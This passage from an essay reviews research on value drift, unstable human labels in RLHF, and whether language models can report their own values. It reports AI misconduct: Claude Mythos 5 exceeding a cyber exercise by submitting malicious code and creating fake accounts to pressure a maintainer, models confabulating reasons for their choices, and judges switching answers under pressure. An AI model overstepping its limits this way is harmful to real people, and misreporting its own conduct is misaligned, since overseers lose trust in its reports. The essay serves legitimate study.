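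In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and GPT-4o kept them through 101 revisions. This fits Foster's bet, although 22 of the 54 runs dropped the vocabulary of at least one of four core values, including honesty and safety.

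The models were much less reliable when they judged their own changes. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". In Stroganov's blind comparison of answers produced by older and newer versions of GPT-5.1's prompt, GPT-5.1 preferred the older version eight times and the newer one three times, with seven ties. In 631 notes explaining or evaluating their changes, the models never considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. The experiment mainly measured what the prompts contained, so it cannot show whether the models' behavior was as stable as the prompts' wording.

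### A simple model of drift

A toy model shows how an agent could drift a long way without ever making a large mistake. Put Nora's honesty on a scale where 0 is her original value and higher numbers mean she is more willing to hide faults. At each sale, the money makes her act b units more laxly than her current value would. Through habit, or because she infers her values from her conduct, her value then moves a fraction α of the way towards the act:

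new value = old value + α × (act − old value) = old value + αb

If α is 0.1 and b is 1, her value moves 0.1 units per sale. After 50 sales it has moved 5 units, but if she checks each sale against the value she holds at the time, she will always find a gap of one unit. She would see the whole change only by comparing her current value with the one she started with.

Pressure moves a value far only if it keeps pushing in the same direction. If each sale were equally likely to make a seller one unit stricter or laxer, her value would typically end up only about 7 units from where it started after 50 sales. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that, by a strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B changed their values in simulated conversations between AI characters. But the shifts tended to favour survival-oriented answers,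 and they distorted the values of the simulated population as a whole.

Such a pressure can arise without anyone intending it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simple simulated agent received rewards for the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common during training, although the reward formula did not include it. Similarly, if smooth talkers sell more cars and are also vaguer about faults, a garage that pays commission may end up with staff who tell customers less about faults.

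Reflection can help in this model by reducing α or b. If Nora recognises that the money influenced her, she can give the act less weight as evidence of what she values. Halving α halves the drift. Listing the faults in the advertisement would reduce b, because it would leave her less room to lie.

Something might also pull her back towards her original value. Suppose that at each sale her value returns a fraction κ of the distance it has moved:

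new distance = old distance + αb − κ × old distance

The distance stops growing when the pull equals the push, which happens at αb/κ. With κ = 0.05, that is 0.1/0.05 = 2.

| Sales | Distance with no pull | With κ = 0.05 | With κ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For the first ten sales, a weak pull makes little difference. Someone who watched Nora for only a few weeks would struggle to tell whether she would level off or keep drifting.

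A real temptation would probably not stay constant. Once Nora is comfortable hiding every fault that costs her money, the money gives her no reason to change her values further. Her drift would then stop even with nothing pulling her back, but by that point her values would allow what she had been tempted to do.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found a similar levelling off in language models. They measured how far each model's word-by-word predictions diverged during a conversation from those of a reference model given the original goal. The divergence settled around a stable level. Reminding the models of the goal lowered that level, for example from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller of two Llama models.

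Dongre and colleagues inferred a restoring force partly from the fact that high divergence tended to fall on the next turn. Random error alone can produce that pattern, because an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. Random error similarly produces a spread in Brehm's free-choice experiments. The effect of the reminders is better evidence that something can pull a model back. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish this kind of drift, in which a model loses track of its task, from a change in its values.

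### What could supply the pull, and what it costs

For Nora, the pull could come from a friend who remembers how she used to talk about honesty, a written promise, or her dealings with people she would never lie to. An AI's developers can create one by penalizing a model during training for moving too far from its starting point. *Value Drifts* (2025) varies the strength of such a penalty to study its effect on the positions models take on contested topics. The models in Stroganov's experiment had another source of pull, because they could rewrite their prompts but the same unchanged network wrote every revision. Each of the five models Stroganov could check ended up closer to the values it had expressed without a prompt than to those of any other model. An agent that could alter its own network might lose this pull.

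The anchor must stay fixed. Nora's memory is a poor anchor because people tend to remember their past in ways that fit their current attitudes. Suppose her memory of her original value moves 1% of the way towards her current value at each sale. With κ still at 0.05, the gap between the two settles at 0.1/0.06, or about 1.7 units, and her honesty seems stable to her. But her remembered and current values both keep moving by about 0.017 units per sale. This is a sixth as fast as her value would drift with no pull towards the anchor, but it never stops. Friends who gradually adopt her standards would cause the same problem.

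A fixed anchor also holds mistaken values in place. Consider the man who grew up despising foreigners, and suppose a decent attitude lies 10 units from where he began. If meeting foreigners pushes him as strongly as money pushes Nora, then with κ = 0.05 he will stop after 2 units. Without the anchor's pull, he would cover all 10 units in 100 steps. His experience and her temptation enter the model in the same way, so no single value of κ can both let him improve and keep her honest.

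It would be better to decide which changes to resist by looking at what causes them. The man's change comes from learning what foreigners are like, and Nora's comes from wanting £900. To help tell such cases apart, we can ask whether a person would accept the change if she knew how it came about. But Nora has to answer that question herself, and she can rationalize her answer too.

She could make this harder by writing down, before she has anything to sell, what would persuade her that buyers already expect hidden faults, such as lower prices for private sales or what buyers say when she asks them. She might then give the list to a friend. To relax her standard later, she would need that evidence, and an argument she thought of while a buyer was waiting would not be enough.

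## Revised preferences as training data for AI

Suppose Nora takes a part-time job comparing answers from an AI assistant. A user asks whether to tell a buyer that a car overheats. Answer A says yes, and answer B says that buyers can do their own checks. Before her own sale, Nora would have picked A. Now she sincerely picks B and thinks she always would have. Companies train AI systems on many thousands of choices like hers, and the record of her choice doesn't show that she has changed her mind.

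### From choices to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices, called labels, to fit a reward model that scores answers. They then train the AI system to give answers that score highly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is an answer's score:

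P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and a gap of 1.39 makes it 80%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. This method assumes each answer has a fixed strength, which the labels reflect with some noise. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that developers usually make the stronger assumption that people would express the same preferences however they were asked, so one label per pair is enough.

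Random mistakes do limited damage. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 40 labels are flipped at random, about 56 labels will still be for A. But if 40 of those 80 annotators have sold cars and come to prefer B, only 40 labels will be for A, and the reward model will rank B higher. Collecting more labels from similar people would not help.

### Annotators who explain the wrong answer

Wu adapted the choice-blindness procedure to this kind of work. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised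 the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

However, only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the substituted answer. 69 fitted the answer the person had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify. Wu attributes the 69 to implicit memory, but some of the people who gave them may have noticed the switch and kept quiet, as many did in Grassi and colleagues' experiments. Nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

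Wu argues that it makes no difference to developers whether annotators notice a swap without saying so, because an annotator who doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label behind. But the swap came after the choice, when the website already had the correct label. A missed swap therefore shows that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to check them, not that the label was wrong. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the study cannot show whether defending the wrong answer changed anyone's preference, as it did with faces. No replication seems to have appeared yet.

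### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Wu tested fifteen of them on 200 pairs of answers. After a judge had picked an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

The judges could detect the error by checking their first replies, which were still in the conversation. When Wu restricted the first reply to a choice without reasons, four judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still detected nearly every error, so Wu's summary that detection relies on shallow text matching fits only some of the judges.

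Most judges switched to the other answer when the message correctly stated their choice but said the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. The median rate was 91% among thirteen judges (a coding error invalidated this test for the other two). A user's disagreement can be a reason to reconsider a close call, but it hardly justifies switching nine times out of ten. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models may do better.

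Models can also stick to their earlier answers too often. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to keep an answer presented as its own, but was much less likely to keep one attributed to another model.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To see how much bad labels matter, Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 pairs after randomly flipping some of the labels. Wu measured the signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, barely moved. The figures for the smaller model were:

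| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the model with unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Random flips should have roughly this effect. If 80% of labels favour an answer and a random fifth of all labels are flipped, 68% still favour it. The score gap that fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but the same answer still scores higher. Halving every score would not change which answer a reward model ranks highest, so a halved signal matters less than the changed rankings, which an accuracy check would largely miss.

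Wu then used the reward models to select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from samples of 1 to 64. The model trained on unaltered labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less selection improved the answers. With 50% of the labels flipped, selection did no better than picking at random, even though the selecting model's own score for its chosen answer kept rising as the sample grew.

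This illustrates Goodhart's law well, but the result was inevitable in the extreme case, where half the labels were flipped at random. Those labels are effectively random, and the highest of 64 random scores tends to beat the highest of two, as with Nora's excuses. No person checked the selected answers, so "quality" here means the score from another reward model. It was less predictable that the smaller model, trained on random labels, still tended to score longer answers higher.

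Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, but flipping the least clear ones nearly destroyed it, and those are the preferences people are most likely to lose track of. However, Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators with no stable preference would flip only about half of theirs. They would flip nearly all of them only under a shared pressure in one direction.

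### Giving the same label twice

A more direct test of a label is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the researchers responded by training their reward model only on the strong preferences.

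In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and 404 of them completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. When participants saw the same pair again, they changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. AI models trained on individual participants' choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

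Some judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point. But they were judging how similar the responses were, which depends less on taste than judging which one is better.

The largest swings in ratings come from two existing datasets reanalysed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100, and a reworded version a rating of 0. Slips of the mouse could explain some of the extremes, but when two prompts meant the same thing, one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

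Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency is more than random noise. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of the 13-point gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

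People can also give different labels while wanting the same thing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare routes in a simple driving game. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. The researchers kept the points system the same but could shift which routes people preferred by training them, showing them extra information or, in some cases, just rewording the question.

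None of this work measures unnoticed revision directly, because an inconsistent label could also reflect boredom, a misreading or a real change of mind. Some of Keswani's participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could come from fatigue, which an AI system should ignore, or from a view becoming clearer with practice, which it should follow. The participants' choices alone could not show which explanation was right.

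### The same behaviour, opposite goals

More data would not solve this problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation cannot work out what that person wants.

They explain behaviour by a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns the goal into action with whatever skill and bias the person has. For any planner there is an opposite one, −p, which treats every goal as p would treat its reverse. It follows that

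(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Nora would tell buyers about the faults if she wanted to be honest and was good at it, but also if she wanted to deceive them and failed every time. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of observation can show which is true.

The second account can't be dismissed as too complicated, because it only adds minus signs and takes hardly any longer to write down than the first. The simplest accounts are no better. In one, Nora wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she always wants exactly what she is doing, so she has never made a mistake, even when she lied for £900. An AI system that adopted this account would be rationalizing on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that a realistic account has to be more complicated because it must specify which of her acts were errors and how bad they were.

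One critic of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument objected that a parallel argument would show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, which suggests that theirs proves too much. The parallel may equally mean that physicists rely on more than simplicity. People often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone.

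RLHF relies on one too. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry formula multiply the score gap by a number, β, for how reliably people choose what they prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

Reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive, so that people tend to pick what they want. The assumption is sensible, but it cannot be confirmed from the labels. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover its rewards, up to a constant. The proof applies to agents who choose rationally, and whether people do so is in doubt here.

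### The earlier report or the later one

We therefore cannot tell from Nora's labels before and after the sale whether the £900 distorted her later answer or changed what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity in cases where someone is manipulated into behaving differently. An observer can say that the person's goal has changed, or that the person has the same goal and can no longer pursue it.

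A developer could adopt a rule for which of a person's changing preferences to serve, such as always following the latest report, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) found serious flaws in all eight approaches it compared. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that serves his current preferences gains by converting him, because the total score is positive from the third theory on. A system that serves his original preferences shows him none, but if he had started as a believer, it would have kept him one. The paper also considers allowing influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, but such cautious rules often leave the system unable to do anything.

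*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using the system, so the system helps produce the labels it learns from. An assistant trained on labels like Nora's would tell other sellers that buyers can do their own checks. Some of these sellers would find this a convenient excuse, and might later become annotators themselves.

Several proposed remedies give some labels more weight than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for individual labels, so that a choice that looks biased counts for less. This avoids discarding all answers to a question that tends to provoke bias, but someone still has to decide which choices look biased. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests modelling people as making good use of limited time and attention, and trusting a decision more if they deliberated longer.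 That extra trust would be a mistake in Nora's case, because she spent the time looking for excuses. Keswani's participants also tended to be slightly less consistent when they took longer.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions, rewording others and varying the order of the answers. These checks would expose someone who scores "Hello" at both 10 and 100, but once Nora has settled on her new principle, she will pass them all. Keswani and colleagues want annotators to give their reasons too. This would help with honest changes of mind, but it would also collect rationalizations. In principle, an observer could look at how a person reaches a decision rather than what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could work for a simple poker-playing program, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

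Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. This seems the most promising remedy for unnoticed revision, especially if they state them before they have anything to defend. If Nora had written down a year ago that sellers should disclose known faults, a developer could show her that statement beside her latest label, remind her of the sale, and ask which one she stands by. The developer would still be assuming that Nora's answer is better when she has the whole history in front of her. That is also a normative assumption, but Nora can at least see it and object.

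## How far language models' reports of their own values can be trusted

A developer could also ask the assistant what it values. An assistant trained on labels like Nora's might say it cares about honesty and then help a seller write an advertisement that never mentions the engine. Developers still have a reason to ask, because they can test only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet. But so far, the answers seem to reveal more about AI assistants in general than about the model giving them.

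### Three tests of a self-report

Suppose an AI assistant says it would always tell a buyer about a known fault. One test is to ask again in different words, or after the assistant has been writing sales copy. If the answer changes, it is hard to know which version to believe. Another test is to have the assistant advise a hundred sellers and count how often it mentions the faults. The hardest test, if researchers could do it, would be to change whatever inside the model steers its advice and then ask again. If the answer stayed the same, it must have come from something other than what steers the advice.

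A model's report of its own values can be consistent or accurate without depending on those values. An assistant that has learned to call itself honest may do so every time, however it behaves. If most assistants are honest, it may even predict its own behaviour correctly by assuming that it is typical, without any information about itself. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar concern from Morris and Plunkett, that a model can describe an internal state accurately without the description depending on that state.

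### GPT-4o's opinion of Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* tested GPT-4o with a version of the essay procedure. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on seven-point scales, using its broad knowledge rather than the essay. In the first experiment, with 150 conversations, its ratings moved towards the position it had argued.

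The second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was told it had a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay. Others told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. According to Harvard's news article on the study, *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after freely writing a favourable essay than after freely writing a critical one. The apparent choice widened the gap in ratings by about a third. This effect remained after the researchers adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays, so better essays did not explain it.

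The researchers call their effects enormous by human standards, with a Cohen's d above 4 between favourable and critical essays in the free-choice group. The comparison with humans is misleading because repeated answers from one model usually vary much less than answers from different people, which makes d larger. The shift in scale points is a better measure, and it is still large.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offered a simpler explanation. A language model generates each word from the text already in the conversation, so praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. Cummins and colleagues repeated the first experiment but sometimes supplied the essay themselves, and the ratings still moved towards the essay's view. A person who reads a stranger's essay has done nothing she needs to justify,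 so this result removes most of the reason to call the shift dissonance.

Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the part of the original study that tested choice, so their findings don't explain why choice made a difference. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) defended their original study with new data and stressed that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient.

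GPT-4o may be imitating what textbooks say about people. The classic account of the experiment says that reminding people they can refuse increases their attitude change. It did not in the 2024 replication, the experiment's largest test, so GPT-4o matched the classic account better than the people in that test did. If people lack this tendency, GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned it from their behavior, but it could have learned it from decades of articles saying that they have it.

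*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that models can reproduce a famous result when the prompt names the experiment. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a person hears several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of people go along with them. In Bose's text version, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it conformed 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models hardly conformed with either prompt.

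The GPT-4o prompts did not name the experiment, but they borrowed wording that dissonance researchers often use. Bose did not test dissonance, or whether hints of that kind are enough. The choice effect could also have come from the wording itself, since small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers unpredictably. To test the textbook explanation, researchers could train one copy of a model on invented articles saying that free choice increases attitude change, and another on articles saying that it reduces it. If the copies then behaved differently in the experiment, that would show that reading about the effect is enough to produce it.

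Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's opinion after writing an essay was a poor guide to what it would have said in a fresh conversation. A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice that they said came from another model. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when they hid it.

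This is hard to reconcile with the idea that authorship makes no difference, because the visible answer had much less influence when it supposedly came from another model. Perhaps authorship matters only for some questions or some models. Keeping an earlier answer is partly reasonable, since it is weak evidence about which latitude is right, but that doesn't explain why the model's own answer had so much more influence than another model's.

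### Stated values and actions

Asking a model in a fresh conversation solves part of the problem, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models and variants to predict their own behaviour on nine existing tests. The tests measured, for example, how often a model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back, lies under pressure or breaks a company's rules. The predictions were fairly consistent but almost unrelated to what the models did.

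Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" and compared each model's behaviour with what other models predicted about themselves. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match between predicted and actual behaviour across situations, and 0 means no relationship.

| Used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
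| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Even when a model was shown the exact questions, its self-predictions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in its behaviour (a correlation of 0.24, squared). They were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own past results, it predicted its remaining results less accurately than a separate model that had read the same record.

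The models were also biased in their own favor. On tests where a high rate meant more harmful behavior, they predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. People show a similar bias, but a model may do this only because its developers trained it to describe itself as harmless.

On some of these tests, the models differed too little for self-knowledge to matter much. Nearly all models find the same school subjects hard, for example, so a model can guess which ones it will fail without any special self-knowledge. But on longer tasks, such as serving customers under a company's rules, the models differed widely, and their self-reports were still poor. The models saw only the opening of those tasks, so their self-reports may have been poor partly because long conversations are hard to forecast. Larger models did no better. Recent models from Anthropic,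 OpenAI and DeepSeek knew more about how AI assistants behave, but not about which tendencies were their own.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions about that behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

Models' answers to personality questionnaires are no more reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings by people who had read their output. The human raters and a separate AI judge largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' answers correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Models that described themselves as wordy also did not reliably write more words.

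People's reports of their own values are not much more reliable than language models'. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), people and models answered a standard questionnaire about values and then chose actions in everyday scenarios. In both groups, the answers matched the actions only weakly. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 find that a model's stated values predict its behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar object that without a comparison with AI assistants in general, these studies can't show that a model is describing itself specifically.

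A more serious gap between words and actions appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026), though nobody came to harm.

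Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

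The model could identify the harm when asked, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the attacks. Its reasoning during the task looks like Nora's reading on the night before the sale, because it kept reaching the conclusion that let it continue. It is harder to say whether anything like a wish was steering it. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar pattern, though nobody has shown that it did so in Mythos 5. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models they had trained began to reinterpret written principles to fit their trained behaviour.

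When developers question a model matters, because Mythos 5's answer to a direct question did not show how it would reason halfway through a task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

### Reasons that follow the choice

A model can also give a reason for something it has already done. Shkolnikov (2026) tested such reasons with two open models in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The test relied on the fact that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually draws one partly at random.

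Shkolnikov told each model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". At that point every conversation was identical, so the model was in the same state in all of them and could not have chosen option 3 in one and option 7 in another. When he later asked which option it had chosen, it named different ones in different conversations, so it was reporting a choice it had never made.

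Once an option had been picked at random and the answer appeared in the conversation, the model stood by it about 99% of the time. When Shkolnikov asked for an explanation, the model justified whichever option had been drawn. Participants in the Swedish card experiments did much the same, except that they had first made a different choice.

The models did better when the prompt had already assigned them a secret option and a reason for it. They later reported both correctly, but both were written in the conversation, so the models only had to read them. This is good evidence that a model can consult a written record, but it provides no evidence of introspection.

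A stated reason might still have influenced a choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer factual questions by choosing among short profiles, then asked which profile they had ruled out and what it lacked. One model said it had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death and asked the question again, the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer.

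Across 387 such cases with four options each, the missing fact changed the model's choice about three and a half times as often as the irrelevant sentence did, counting only the cases where the two had different effects. This suggests that the stated reasons had some influence on the choices. However, the difference was not statistically significant with six options or with a different set of models.

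The clearest result came from the six-option test, where Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one profile. The model chose the edited profile more often when it was the one the model had named than when it was one the model had not mentioned. Editing a rejected profile can therefore change the answer even when the edit has no bearing on the model's reasons. In about a third of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

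Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, came closer to the choice-blindness experiments by altering six models' internal activity so that they mistook the topic of a request. The models wrote about the implanted topic and, when asked to quote the request, nearly always misquoted it to match. Reminding them of the real topic rarely helped. One model blamed the user in 29% of its reasoning after such a reminder, for instance by suggesting that the user had got confused or made a correction, and simply kept to the implanted topic in the rest.

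These reports passed the hardest test in one respect, because they depended on the model's internal state and changed when Ou changed it. They were still wrong, because that state no longer matched the request. A model that sincerely reported a mistaken view of itself would present the same problem. The experiment shows that such errors can happen but doesn't establish how common they are, because the models were fairly small and the alteration was much more drastic than anything participants encountered in the Swedish park study.

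### Evidence that some reports are accurate

Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes report what is going on inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Large models sometimes notice the insertion. It is unclear why Ou's models did not, although their size may be part of the reason.

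*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses Lindsey's strict definition, under which an introspective report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, as Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their behavior. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not directly from the state itself. The researchers changed internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and they found evidence for the causal link and identified some of the components responsible.

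*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) goes further by training models to report simple internal signals in a setting where researchers can check that the reports depend on those signals. The components that detect inserted patterns also helped the models report signals that arise naturally. All this is encouraging, but values are much more complex than these signals.

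*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing reports of values. Researchers trained models to make choices by giving randomly assigned weights to the features of each option. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's light twice as much weight as its rent. The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, in separate conversations where the models could not see their choices. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at about 0.5. After further training on accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75, including for kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

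The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from what people or AI assistants usually prefer. Such guessing was the main problem in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not given them. This is the best evidence so far that a model can describe a lasting influence on its own choices. But the first round of training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, such as "I care about light", which they later recalled without examining how they decide. Nora's belief that she is honest could likewise be something she recalls, and it could stay the same while her conduct changed.

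Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses experiments in which models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. They generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. A different model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

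*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed. It cites Binder and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour, and Song and colleagues, who found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that a model can appear to know itself only because it is being compared with models unlike it, so a fair test has to include a closely related model.

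### Where the comparison with people fails

Like people, models give fluent reasons for choices they did not make and describe themselves more favourably than their conduct warrants. But the resemblance is only partial. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B showed no tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, a mistake people often make. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model has a bias because people have it, or that a shared bias has the same mechanism in both.

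A person who defends a false opinion may still hold it a week later, but GPT-4o's essay about Putin could not influence the model after the conversation ended, because the researchers had turned off the feature that carries information between conversations. The Putin experiments therefore show a changed report, and perhaps a temporary change in whatever produced it, but not a revised value. A model's values can drift only if something lasts, such as stored notes, a rewritten prompt or further training.

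The lack of memory makes models easier to test than people like Nora, who would notice if she were asked about honesty a hundred times. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question many times under identical conditions. Researchers can ask one copy before an essay and another after it, and neither will remember the other's answer. They can also measure a preference precisely before a choice, which would remove most of the artefact that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiments.

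Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal workings in far more detail than they can a living person's brain. This makes the hardest of the three tests possible, but what they find can still mislead them. Ou's models kept attending to the real request, and even attended to it more, but that attention had no effect on the answer. An overseer who checked only where the model was attending would have thought it was on task.

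### What a self-report is good for

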